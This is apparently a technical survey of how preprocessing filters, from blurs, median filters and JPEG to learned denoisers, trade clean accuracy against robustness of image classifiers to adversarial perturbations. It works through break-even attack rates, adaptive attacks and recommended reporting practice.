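Heavy randomness lowers clean accuracy, so designers usually fine-tune the classifier on randomly filtered images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence. Suppose it works perfectly, so that the classifier F gives the same answer with and without the filter t, F(t(x)) = F(x), for every image x and every random choice in t. This includes attacked images, so F(t(x + δ)) = F(x + δ), and any perturbation δ that fools the bare classifier also fools the defended system.

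Training is never perfect in practice, so the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* uses an artificial task to study the stages short of perfect training. The input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean +1 or −1, depending on the label. The classifier predicts the label from the number's sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1, and the attacker may shift the input by up to 1.

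| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share still correct under attack, of inputs first classified correctly | Share still correct under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness with the third column, which counts only inputs the classifier got right before the attack. By that measure, the random shift helps at first, but the benefit disappears as retraining and voting restore clean accuracy. The last column, calculated from the same formulas, counts all inputs, as robust accuracy normally does, and it never changes. The apparent gain arose entirely because the defence made the classifier wrong about more inputs before the attack, which excluded them from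 the third column.

The problem is clearer with a weaker attacker. If the attacker can shift the input by at most 0.5, the random shift without retraining raises the share in the third column from 82.2% to 85.7% but lowers the share of all inputs that survive from 69.1% to 60.9%.

Gao and colleagues also observed this loss of protection on real images. They used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a defence that applies up to six random transformations, including Gaussian blur, median blur and rounding of colour values. After fine-tuning, clean accuracy rose above 90%, but the same attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise at a level of 0.3 or more, an attacker could hardly ever force a chosen label before fine-tuning, but could do so much more often afterwards.

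### Whether fixed filters lose their protection too

The core of this argument also applies to a fixed (non-random) filter h. If F(h(x)) = F(x) for every image, attacked or not, the filter doesn't change any answers. In the artificial task, adding 1 to every input lowers clean accuracy from 84.1% to 73.9%. Retraining moves the decision boundary by 1, which restores the undefended classifier and its vulnerability to attack.

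A shift is easy to undo because it destroys no information. A retrained network can also undo a filter that only weakens a pattern. For example, a 3×3 mean filter reduces a single-pixel checkerboard to one ninth of its amplitude, but the network can give what remains nine times the weight. The network then magnifies an attacker's checkerboard by the same factor.

Retraining can't recover information that a filter has completely erased. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a filter that deletes all the weak features leaves a retrained classifier with 95% accuracy, with or without an attack. The condition F(h(x)) = F(x) is also stricter than training with a fixed filter requires. The classifier only has to be right about filtered images, because it never receives unfiltered ones.

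The argument therefore applies only partly to fixed filters. A fixed filter can still protect the network after retraining if it removes what the attacker needs, but it becomes less effective where the network learns to compensate. Gao and colleagues tested random defences, so their experiments don't show how well blur or JPEG would work. A designer can find out by running the same adaptive attack before and after retraining.

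*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) describes how an attacker can also target a learned denoiser itself, so that its output contains more noise than the attacked input image.

### The break-even attack rate

Whether a filter is worth its cost depends on how often attacks occur. Let L be the clean loss, the drop in clean accuracy that the filter causes, and G the robust gain, the rise in robust accuracy. If attackers have perturbed a share q of the inputs, the filter costs (1 − q)·L points of overall accuracy and gains q·G points. The two are equal at the break-even attack rate:

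q* = L / (L + G)

The filter raises overall accuracy above q* and lowers it below q*. If G is zero or negative and the filter reduces clean accuracy at all, it never raises overall accuracy.

A hypothetical filter lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 86%. Under static attack, it raises robust accuracy from 10% to 40%, so L = 4, G = 30 and q* = 4/34, or about 12%. Under adaptive attack, it raises robust accuracy only from 10% to 13%, so q* = 4/7, or about 57%. If attackers have perturbed 20% of the inputs, the system is right 74% of the time without the filter. With the filter, it is right 76.8% of the time under static attack and 71.4% under adaptive attack. A designer who tested only the static attack would therefore install the filter, even though it lowers overall accuracy in this example when attackers adapt to it.

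The formula gives widely different break-even rates for real networks. Wang and colleagues' smoothing of a network's first layer lowered clean accuracy by 22.5 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 8.3, which puts the break-even rate at 73%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points and reached 45.8% accuracy under PGD. If the ordinary network gets nothing right under that attack, the break-even rate is about 15%.

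The right value of G depends on what the attackers know. Gao and colleagues accept that random filters make attacks harder for someone who knows little about them and can send the system only a few queries. But keeping the filter secret offers limited protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which deals with files instead of photographs, notes that attackers can often estimate the preprocessing because there are few common choices. If half the attackers in the invented example are adaptive, the average gain is 16.5 points and the break-even rate is about 20%.

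The formula also weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake on an attacked input does w times as much harm as one on a clean input, the break-even rate becomes L / (L + w·G). With w = 10, the break-even rate for the adaptive case in the example falls from 57% to 12%. A filter may therefore be worth using in a door-security system even if it would be a poor choice for sorting holiday photographs.

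A defence with no clean loss has a break-even rate of zero, so any gain in robustness makes it worthwhile. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) makes this argument for postprocessing, which keeps the classifier's label and distorts only the scores that an attacker sees. This can mislead attackers who rely on those scores, but it does nothing against perturbations that already fool the classifier.

### What to report

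An evaluation that allows others to judge the trade-off contains the following:

- Both accuracies on the same images, as shares of all of them. The number of images matters when the gain is small. Suppose the invented adaptive gain of 3 points comes from 1,000 images, with the filter correcting 50 answers and spoiling 20. The 95% confidence interval for the gain then runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 points, which puts the break-even rate anywhere between 46% and 74%.
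- The undefended baseline, with its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under an attack aimed directly at it. Without these two figures, nobody can calculate L or G.
- The full strength curve, with clean and robust accuracy at every filter setting tried. A single setting may be the one that happened to look best on the test images.
- An adaptive attack on the complete system, with the perturbation limit and the attacker's knowledge stated. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Two attacks that each fool a different half of the images would each suggest 50% robust accuracy, when the true figure is zero. The attack settings need to be strong as well: Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, defeated a filter-based detector almost every time just by strengthening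 existing attacks.
- Repeated runs for random defences, with the number of runs and the rule for combining them. *Stochastic Security* recommends judging such a defence by its average output over enough draws. If the system decides from a single draw, the report should also say whether an attacker may try again. An attacked image that the system classifies correctly 90% of the time will get through at least once in ten tries with a probability of 65%. The runs should include a version with the randomness switched off where possible, since *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps.
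- The checks for gradient masking, including at least an attack with no perturbation limit, an attack that uses no gradients and a graph of robust accuracy against the limit.

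## Choosing the filter

The type of filter determines what the classifier loses from a clean image. A plain blur weakens all fine detail, while other fixed filters spare strong edges or large shapes. Learned denoisers are neural networks trained on examples of attacked images. Several of these designs lower clean accuracy by less than two points and do well under static attack. But when researchers later retested some of them with adaptive attacks, accuracy under attack fell to zero for most.

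### Filters that take weighted averages

The mean filter, the Gaussian filter, the bilateral filter and non-local means all replace each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

new value at p = Σ w(p, q) · x(q) / Σ w(p, q)

x(q) is the value of pixel q, and both sums run over every pixel q in a window around p, including p itself. The filters differ only in the weight w(p, q). In the table, d is the distance between p and q in pixels, and D is the root-mean-square difference between the small patch around p and the patch around q.

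| Filter | Weight w(p, q) | Strength settings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | window size |
| Gaussian | exp(−d²/2s²) | width s |
| Bilateral | exp(−d²/2s²) · exp(−(x(p) − x(q))²/2r²) | width s, contrast setting r |
| Non-local means | exp(−D²/a²) | strength a, patch size, search window |

The mean and Gaussian filters weight pixels by position alone, so they blur an object's outline as readily as they blur noise. The bilateral filter also gives less weight to pixels whose brightness differs greatly from that of the pixel being filtered.

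Suppose the window is 5×5, s is 1 pixel and r is 20 brightness steps. One part of the image has a vertical edge between a dark area of value 50 and a bright area of value 200. Another part has a fine texture of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, that alternate between 120 and 130.

| Pattern | Before filtering | After Gaussian | After bilateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, pixel values from left to right | 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200 | 50, 58, 95, 155, 192, 200 | unchanged |
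| Fine texture, difference between stripes | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The same texture with stronger contrast | 60 | 1.4 | 58.7 |

At the edge, the bright pixels differ from the dark ones by 150 steps. The bilateral filter multiplies the Gaussian weight between them by exp(−150²/800), which is practically zero, so it averages each pixel only with others on the same side. In the faint texture, neighbouring stripes differ by 10 steps and keep 88% of their Gaussian weight, so the filter smooths them almost as much as a Gaussian filter would.

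The bilateral filter therefore preserves fine detail only where contrast is strong. It erases faint fur or fabric along with a faint perturbation, which may partly explain why the bilateral filter of Stalder and colleagues lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points even after retraining. The filter also lets an attacker hide changes in strong texture. If the attacker turns stripes of 100 and 160 into 92 and 168, the filter passes the whole change to the classifier.

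Non-local means compares patches instead of single pixels. A brick wall contains many similar patches, so the filter can average each line of mortar with others like it and keep the pattern. At a low strength a, it would also keep the faint stripes in the example, because each bright stripe has many others to average with. Irregular noise has no such matches and averages out, but a perturbation that repeats regularly across the image would remain because its patches match each other.

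### Median filter, anisotropic diffusion and total variation

The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a window around it, and the size of that window sets the filter's strength. The filter leaves a long straight edge unchanged, because most pixels in a window centred next to the edge lie on the same side as the centre. But it erodes corners. In a 3×3 window centred on the corner pixel of a bright square, only four of the nine pixels are bright, so the corner pixel turns dark.

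Anisotropic diffusion smooths the image in many small steps. In each step, every pixel moves towards its four direct neighbours:

x(p) ← x(p) + λ · Σ g(x(q) − x(p)) · (x(q) − x(p)), with g(u) = exp(−(u/K)²)

The function g is close to 1 for small differences and close to 0 for large ones, so brightness flows within an area but hardly crosses an edge. With λ = 0.2 and K = 20, one step shrinks the difference between the faint stripes from 10 to 3.8, and a second step shrinks it to 0.9. The brightness difference of 150 at the edge stays as it was. The number of steps and the contrast setting K control the smoothing strength.

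Total variation minimization, which Guo and colleagues call total variance minimization, looks for a new image z that stays close to the original x but has as little change between neighbouring pixels as possible. It minimises

½ · Σ (z(p) − x(p))² + λ · Σ |z(p) − z(q)|

where the second sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels and λ sets the strength. The result has flat areas with sharp borders. A line w pixels wide on a plain background loses about 2λ/w of its contrast. With λ = 10, a cat's whisker one pixel wide and 60 steps brighter than its background keeps 40 of those steps, whereas a band ten pixels wide keeps 58. The filter thus reduces clean accuracy mainly through small and thin features, although unlike a mean filter it doesn't widen them.

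### Filters that round

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels:

new value = round(x · (2ᵇ − 1)/255) · 255/(2ᵇ − 1)

Bit-depth reduction never mixes neighbouring pixels, so outlines stay sharp, but gentle shading turns into bands of flat colour. With b = 2 bits per channel, the only values left are 0, 85, 170 and 255. With b = 5, the remaining values are about 8 apart, so most clean images look nearly unchanged. However, a perturbation of 8 then moves almost every value it touches to the next level, so the filter doesn't remove it.

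JPEG compression rounds frequencies instead of colours. Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, describe the procedure:

1. Separate the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Reduce the resolution of the colour channels.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and express every block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform to very fine.
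4. Divide the amount c of each pattern by a fixed number Q and round the result to a whole number.
5. Store the whole numbers without further loss.

The software multiplies by Q when it opens the file, so each amount c becomes Q · round(c/Q). The quality setting scales all the values of Q. At quality 50, the example table in the JPEG standard gives the brightness channel a Q of 16 for its uniform pattern and 99 for its finest pattern. In the finest pattern, an amount of 45 becomes 0, but an amount of 55 becomes 99. JPEG usually removes weak fine detail, but it can nearly double an amount just above Q/2.

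### What fixed filters cost on clean images

Shaham and colleagues compared JPEG with several related filters on 1,000 ImageNet-like pictures, without retraining the classifiers. All of these filters write the image as a sum of simple patterns, known as basis functions, and drop or weaken some of them. Two use wavelets, which are short ripples that each cover only a small part of the picture. Wavelet approximation keeps just the coarse ones, which leaves an image with a quarter of the pixels, and then enlarges it again. Soft-thresholding moves the amount c of every wavelet towards zero by a threshold t:

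new amount = sign(c) · max(0, |c| − t)

With t = 10, an amount of 60 becomes 50 and an amount of 8 becomes 0. Principal component analysis (PCA) derives the patterns from the image itself and keeps those that account for most of its variation.

| Filter | Clean accuracy, Inception-v3 | Clean accuracy, Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Soft-thresholding of wavelets | 91.1% | 94.1% |
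| Wavelet approximation | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| JPEG, quality 23 | 88.3% | 91.2% |
| Low-pass filter | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| PCA on the whole image | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| PCA on 13×13 patches | 73.0% | 81.1% |

The filters differ widely in how much clean accuracy they lose, but this partly reflects their settings. Shaham and colleagues chose each filter's strength for its performance under static attack, so a gentler JPEG or PCA setting would have reduced clean accuracy less. The loss also depends on the network. Every filter reduced Inception-v4's clean accuracy less than Inception-v3's, and *DRIFT* reports a much wider spread for JPEG at quality 50, with clean accuracy between 74% and 81% on three networks but only 45% on ResNet-v2. The ResNet-v2 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy JPEG usually loses.

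Under static attack, JPEG did as well as or better than the other filters in most of Shaham and colleagues' tests, though soft-thresholding did better against large FGSM perturbations. Choosing JPEG over soft-thresholding therefore meant somewhat better protection but 2.8 points less clean accuracy on Inception-v3.

They also tried two attacks that take the filter into account, BPDA and the filtered gradient attack. The second applies the filter to the gradient before using it, so the perturbation consists mostly of patterns the filter lets through. If the columns of a matrix B are the patterns the filter keeps, the attacker replaces the gradient g with B·Bᵀ·g. JPEG again did best, but both attacks took only a single step. *DRIFT* reports that JPEG's accuracy is 0% on all four networks under a 40-step attack with a limit of 4/255.

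### Pixel deflection and JPEG for neural networks

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, set out to keep clean accuracy high by changing very few pixels. Classifiers tolerate a little random damage to an image, whereas a perturbation depends on many pixels acting together. The defence works as follows:

1. Pick a random pixel.
2. Check a heat map of where the classifier finds its evidence. The more important the pixel, the more likely the defence is to leave it alone.
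3. Otherwise, replace it with another random pixel from a small square around it.
4. Repeat this 100 times, which changes about 0.1% of the pixels at most.
5. Soft-threshold the wavelets of the result to smooth out the replaced pixels and some of the perturbation.

An attack could distort the heat map by changing the classifier's top prediction. The correct class tends to remain among the five most probable after an attack, so Prakash and colleagues average the maps for those five classes, halving the weight at each rank.

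The test used a ResNet-50 and only images that it classified correctly without an attack. A majority vote over ten runs of the defence kept 98.9% of those answers. Since the network was right on 76% of all images, the defence lowers accuracy on clean images by at most 0.8 points. On the same test images, the defence raised accuracy from 20.0% to 81.5% under a static FGSM attack and from 4.8% to 98.0% under a static Carlini-Wagner attack.

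Most of the defence's protection against FGSM came from replacing pixels. Pixel replacement without any smoothing kept 97.4% of the clean answers and gave 79.7% under FGSM, while smoothing the wavelets alone kept 98.7% but gave only 40.6%. JPEG alone kept 96.1% and gave 49.1%. The wavelet step repaired some of the damage that pixel replacement did to clean images.

The type of threshold strongly affects performance on clean images. A hard threshold deletes small wavelet coefficients and leaves large ones unchanged. With it, the defence kept only 39.5% of answers on clean images, which Prakash and colleagues attribute to excessive blurring. A single soft threshold for the whole image kept 96.1%. Prakash and colleagues chose a soft threshold with a separate value for each wavelet band, estimated from the noise and the detail in that band.

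Prakash and colleagues also compared how often different filters restored the right answer after a successful static attack. DeepFool, one of the attacks, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.

| Filter | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit colour | 5.7% | 2.2% | 31.0% | 95.7% |
| 2-bit colour | 13.2% | 51.1% | 28.6% | 17.0% |
| Median, 2×2 | 35.8% | 42.2% | 71.4% | 89.4% |
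| Median, 3×3 | 26.4% | 44.4% | 50.0% | 72.3% |
| Non-local means, stronger setting | 22.6% | 44.4% | 54.8% | 93.6% |
| Pixel deflection with wavelets | 76.9% | 92.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |

The Carlini-Wagner results make light filters look better than they are. That attack stops at the smallest change that works, so its images are only just misclassified, and a slight disturbance often restores the correct answer. Reducing colour to five bits undid 95.7% of these attacks but only 2.2% of those made with repeated FGSM, which pushes images further past the decision boundary. Two-bit colour restored far fewer of the Carlini-Wagner images, probably because it damaged the pictures.

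The choice of filter made less difference for the smoothing step after pixel deflection. Accuracy averaged over six attacks was 87.5% with wavelets, 84.1% with anisotropic diffusion, 78.1% with a bilateral filter and 77.3% with total variation minimization.

*Feature Distillation*, by Liu and colleagues (2019), builds on JPEG. Ordinary JPEG discards the fine patterns that people notice least, but classifiers use some of those patterns. In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe this method as a two-stage filter. One stage rounds the frequencies to remove the perturbation, and the other uses rounding suited to a neural network to undo the distortion from excessive filtering. They object that the method still loses some information and does little against slight perturbations. The redesign also keeps JPEG's main weakness as a defence, since an attacker can use BPDA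 to get past rounding whatever the values of Q.

### Why matching pixels is not enough

A learned denoiser is a neural network that cleans an attacked image. It can be trained to minimise the pixel difference between the cleaned image x̂ and the original x, ‖x̂ − x‖. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found that a denoiser trained this way can remove most of the perturbation and still leave the classifier wrong.

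The first denoiser squeezed the whole image through a narrow middle layer and lost so much detail that clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. The second, a U-Net, had shortcuts that carried fine detail past the middle layer, and it predicted only the noise to subtract. This brought clean accuracy back to 75.3%. Under static attack at a limit of 16/255, the U-Net cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% without any defence.

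To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how far the attacked image moved the output of each layer l of the classifier:

E(l) = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

The denoiser left only a small error in the pixels, but this error grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, it was almost as large as the error from the original attack and much larger than the error from random noise. To illustrate the growth, if each of ten layers increased the relative error by half, an error of 1% would grow to 58%. The remaining perturbation grows more than random noise because it still points in a direction that the classifier is sensitive to.

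Liao and colleagues therefore changed the denoiser's training target. Their guided denoiser minimises ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖, the difference between the classifier's outputs for the cleaned image x̂ and the original image x at a layer l near the top. The classifier stays fixed during training. They tried matching its last convolutional features and its class scores, and they also trained a version directly on the correct labels.

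| What the denoiser learned to match | Clean accuracy | Static attack, 4/255 | Static attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Pixels (U-Net) | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Features of the last convolutional layer | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Class scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| Correct labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

Training the denoiser to match class scores lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Against the static attack at 4/255, that gives a break-even attack rate of 0.8%. An adversarially trained version of the same classifier lost no clean accuracy, at 76.9%, but classified only 69.8% of the same attacked images correctly. The denoiser needed only 30,000 clean images for training. When Liao and colleagues kept 250 of the 1,000 classes out of its training, it still raised attacked accuracy on those classes from 15.4% to 73.9%, with a loss of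 0.3 points in clean accuracy. An entry using the feature-matching version beat 106 other teams to win a 2017 competition on defences.

The figures also show that the attacks were weak. The denoiser trained on labels scored higher on images attacked at 4/255 than on clean ones. An attacker who knew about the denoiser could have done better by submitting the clean images unchanged.

The guided denoiser's output differs more from the original image, pixel by pixel, than the attacked image does. Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser works partly by adding a perturbation of its own that favours the right answer. This explains how it can match the classifier's features so closely, but it also means the protection depends on a pattern an attacker can try to counteract.

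### Predicted filters and additive corrections

A denoiser that adds a correction to an image can introduce any pattern. *AdvFilter* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with a network that predicts a separate small filter for each pixel, which combines neighbouring values into the new one. Both kinds of network were trained with an image-level loss, which matches pixels, and with a semantic-level loss, which matches the classifier's features, as Liao and colleagues had done. Each test used 1,000 images. One of the datasets, SVHN, consists of photographed house numbers.

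| Clean accuracy | No denoiser | Additive, image loss | Per-pixel filter, image loss | Additive, semantic loss | Per-pixel filter, semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet-like images | 91.3% | 91.4% | 92.8% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| VGG16, ImageNet-like images | 84.7% | 84.6% | 84.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| ResNet50, SVHN | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 89.1% | 91.1% |

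Huang and colleagues emphasise the top row, where the per-pixel filter with an image-level loss raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points. That gain does not appear in the other three rows, and on CIFAR-10 the same design lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. The additive denoiser with an image-level loss seems not to lower clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it also matched the undefended network's accuracy at every attack strength, evidently because it had learned to leave those images almost unchanged.

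Per-pixel filtering did better than additive denoising under static PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.01 (about 2.5/255), accuracy was 7.5% without a denoiser, at most 7.6% with an additive denoiser and over 42% with either per-pixel filter. The best balance was on SVHN, where the per-pixel filter with a semantic-level loss lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and raised accuracy under attack from 4.0% to 75.6% at a limit of 0.03 (close to 8/255).

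On the ImageNet-like images, the denoisers gave almost no protection against realistic attacks. At a perturbation limit of 0.001, the per-pixel filter with a semantic-level loss raised ResNet50's accuracy from 26.8% to 54.9%. But a perturbation that small is only a quarter of a brightness step, so saving the attacked picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round it away. At a limit of 0.01, accuracy stayed below 1% with every denoiser in the comparison.

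When trained only on strong attacks, the per-pixel filter reached 52.5% accuracy at a limit of 0.01, but its clean accuracy fell to 79.1%. Huang and colleagues' full system runs both kinds of filter and blends their outputs. Its clean accuracy was 92.3%, but its accuracy at 0.01 was 3.4%, so blending lost most of the stronger filter's protection. All of these attacks were made without taking the denoiser into account.

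Pramanick and colleagues denoise images with a transformer, a newer type of network, which processes the image and its wavelets together. They found most of the perturbation in the fine wavelets but kept these because the classifier relies on them. After training the denoiser, they retrain the classifier on denoised images. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), this retraining raised accuracy under PGD from 74.81% to 83.29%. The 92.11% clean accuracy in their comparison is for the undefended classifier, so it can't be used to calculate the defence's loss of clean accuracy. Their attacks are static as well.

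### Denoisers under adaptive attack

Pixel deflection and the guided denoiser both appeared at CVPR 2018 and failed an adaptive test that year. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used the designers' code and trained models. With perturbations limited to 4/255, they reduced the accuracy of both defences on ImageNet to 0%.

The guided denoiser is an ordinary neural network without randomness, so PGD can follow the gradient through the denoiser and the classifier together. The attack produced the attacker's chosen label every time. Pixel deflection has a step without a usable gradient, which Prakash and colleagues had counted as an advantage. Athalye and Carlini used BPDA to get past this step and forced a chosen label on 97% of images, counting a success only if at least nine of ten random runs gave that label.

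Liao and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their attacks were what Carlini and Wagner call oblivious, meaning that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Athalye and Carlini reply that a serious attacker would consider the possibility that a defence is in place.

*DRIFT* includes adaptive attacks in its own evaluation. The defence puts four small learned filters in front of a fixed classifier and picks one at random for each image. Every filter adds a correction to the image:

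f(x) = x + Conv(ReLU(Conv(x)))

Conv is a 3×3 convolution with learned weights, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The original image passes straight through, so the filter only has to learn a small change, which helps clean accuracy. On ViT-B/16, the design reached 80.5% clean accuracy, compared with 75.8% for a stack of four convolutions without the direct path. Its robust accuracy was also higher.

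Training encourages the four filters to have different gradients, which should make a perturbation that works against one filter less likely to work against another. The similarity between the gradients through two filters is measured as the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The table shows accuracy under 40-step PGD at 4/255, with EOT averaging five random draws per step.

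| Network | Clean accuracy | EOT with exact gradients | EOT with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.66% | 53.78% | 60.19% |
| Inception-v3 | 80.96% | 50.40% | 53.68% |
| DeiT-S | 82.42% | 48.15% | 57.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.48% | 56.74% | 64.17% |

In *DRIFT*, the attack is stronger with exact gradients than with BPDA, though the text emphasises the BPDA results. The filters are differentiable, so approximating their gradient only makes the attack less precise.

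Separating the gradients helped mainly against adaptive attacks. Without the training terms that separate the gradients, accuracy on ResNet-v2 under static PGD was 75.66%, almost the same as the full system's 76.19%. Under adaptive PGD, it was 3.70%, compared with 53.78% for the full system.

The adaptive figures warrant caution. *DRIFT* describes clean accuracy as close to that of the undefended networks but doesn't list those networks' scores, so the loss in clean accuracy is unknown. Many of its percentages are exact multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of only 189 images. At that size, the 95% confidence interval around a clean accuracy of 84.66% would extend about five percentage points either way.

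The attack also gets stronger with more averaging. On ViT-B/16, robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 57.6% with five draws per step to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty. An attacker with access to the filters wouldn't need random draws. There are only four filters, so computing one gradient through each gives the exact average with a fifth of the computation of twenty draws. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 38.6%, and an attack that uses less computation might lower it.

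## Setting the filter strength

Clean accuracy normally falls as a filter gets stronger. Accuracy on attacked images usually rises at first, because the filter removes more of the perturbation than of the picture. It falls again once little perturbation is left and the filter mostly removes information the classifier needs. The filter strength that gives the highest accuracy on attacked images depends on the images, the network and the attack.

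### Why accuracy under attack rises and then falls

A simplified example reproduces this shape. A Gaussian filter of width s multiplies the amplitude of a wave pattern that repeats every λ pixels by exp(−2π²s²/λ²), so it weakens fine patterns much sooner than coarse ones. Suppose the correct label gets 10 points from a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, and an attacker adds a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels and lowers that label's score by 12 points. The classifier chooses the correct label if that label scores above 4, the score of its closest rival.

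| Filter width s, in pixels | Score on the clean image | Score on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 10.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

At a width of 1, the filter removes 71% of the attacker's pattern but only 7% of the picture's, and the classifier recovers the correct label. The attacked score peaks at a width of about 1.5. At a width of 4, the filter removes all of the attack, but the classifier gets even the clean image wrong. Images differ in how much evidence they contain and how fine it is, so these sudden changes average out into a smooth curve over a whole test set.

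In *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*, Ziyadinov and Tereshonok (2023) blurred an image and its FGSM perturbation separately and measured how closely each still matched its original. They too found that widening the filter reduced the match faster for the perturbation than for the image.

### A sweep over 39,156 ImageNet images

Tang and colleagues measured the curve on the ImageNet images that a pretrained ResNet-152 classified correctly. They attacked each image with 20 steps of PGD, once at a limit of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) and once at 0.05 (about 13/255), and stored the results so that they could test every filter on the same attacked images. They tried seven filters and dropped three that scored 20–30% lower than the rest. They kept the mean filter, the bilateral filter, anisotropic diffusion and modified curvature motion, which treats a colour image as a surface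 and smooths it by shrinking its area. They set the strength of the first two by window size and of the other two by the number of passes.

For all four filters, accuracy at both limits rose to a peak and then fell as filter strength increased. At its best fixed number of passes, anisotropic diffusion gave 72.2% accuracy at the lower limit and 55.5% at the higher one.

The attacks were static, so the peaks show the best strengths only against an attacker who does not account for the filter. Tang and colleagues also stored the PGD images as JPEG files, so lossy compression altered the perturbations before smoothing. They chose each filter's settings for the highest accuracy on attacked images but did not report clean accuracy at those settings, so the experiment does not show how much clean accuracy is lost at the peaks.

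They then kept each filter at its best strength and varied the number of PGD steps from 1 to 100. Accuracy fell and stayed low without a filter, but with one it fell and then partly recovered as the number of steps grew. However, the tests with 50 or more steps used a subset of 5,000 images. The later steps probably fitted the perturbation to details of the network's response that smoothing destroys. A longer static attack can therefore make a filter look better. An adaptive attacker would check each step against the filtered system and keep the most damaging result.

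### Choosing the strength for each image in hindsight

A single strength for all images is a compromise. For each attacked image, Tang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of anisotropic diffusion passes, up to 30, that restored the right label. Using the best number for each image would raise accuracy from 72.2% to 83.6% at the lower attack limit and from 55.5% to 70.1% at the higher one. The remaining 16.4% and 29.9% of images were misclassified at every number of passes tested.

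This choice uses the true label, which a working system doesn't have. It also gives each image up to 30 chances, so an image counts as rescued even if the right label appears only once. If each pass had an independent 5% chance of producing the right label, it would appear at least once for 79% of images. Successive passes produce similar pictures, so chance rescues far fewer images than that, but the gains of 11.4 and 14.6 points are still upper limits. Tang and colleagues left designing a practical method to later work.

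The results also varied widely between classes. With anisotropic diffusion, accuracy under attack was below 20% for the worst ImageNet class and almost 100% for the best. For each of three filters, Tang and colleagues could pick a subset of more than 20,000 images on which that filter scored 100% and the other two scored between 88.5% and 93.8%. Images used for tuning therefore need the same mix of subjects as the images the system will process.

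### Colour depth, median windows and non-local means

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, measured clean accuracy at several settings of three filters, without retraining the networks. They also ran nine to eleven static attacks per dataset, each on 100 images that the network had classified correctly. The last column of the table gives the average over these attacks. The non-local means filter compared 3×3 patches within an 11×11 search window, at a strength of 4.

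| Dataset | Filter | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under static attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.43% | 13.00% |
| | 1-bit colour | 99.33% | 62.70% |
| | Median, 2×2 | 99.28% | 48.10% |
| | Median, 3×3 | 98.95% | 55.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.84% | 2.27% |
| | 5-bit colour | 94.55% | 20.55% |
| | 4-bit colour | 93.11% | 44.82% |
| | Non-local means | 91.18% | 53.00% |
| | Median, 2×2 | 89.29% | 77.27% |
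| ImageNet | None | 69.70% | 2.78% |
| | 5-bit colour | 69.40% | 30.56% |
| | 4-bit colour | 68.00% | 52.11% |
| | Non-local means | 65.40% | 57.11% |
| | Median, 2×2 | 65.40% | 68.11% |
| | Median, 3×3 | 62.10% | 67.22% |

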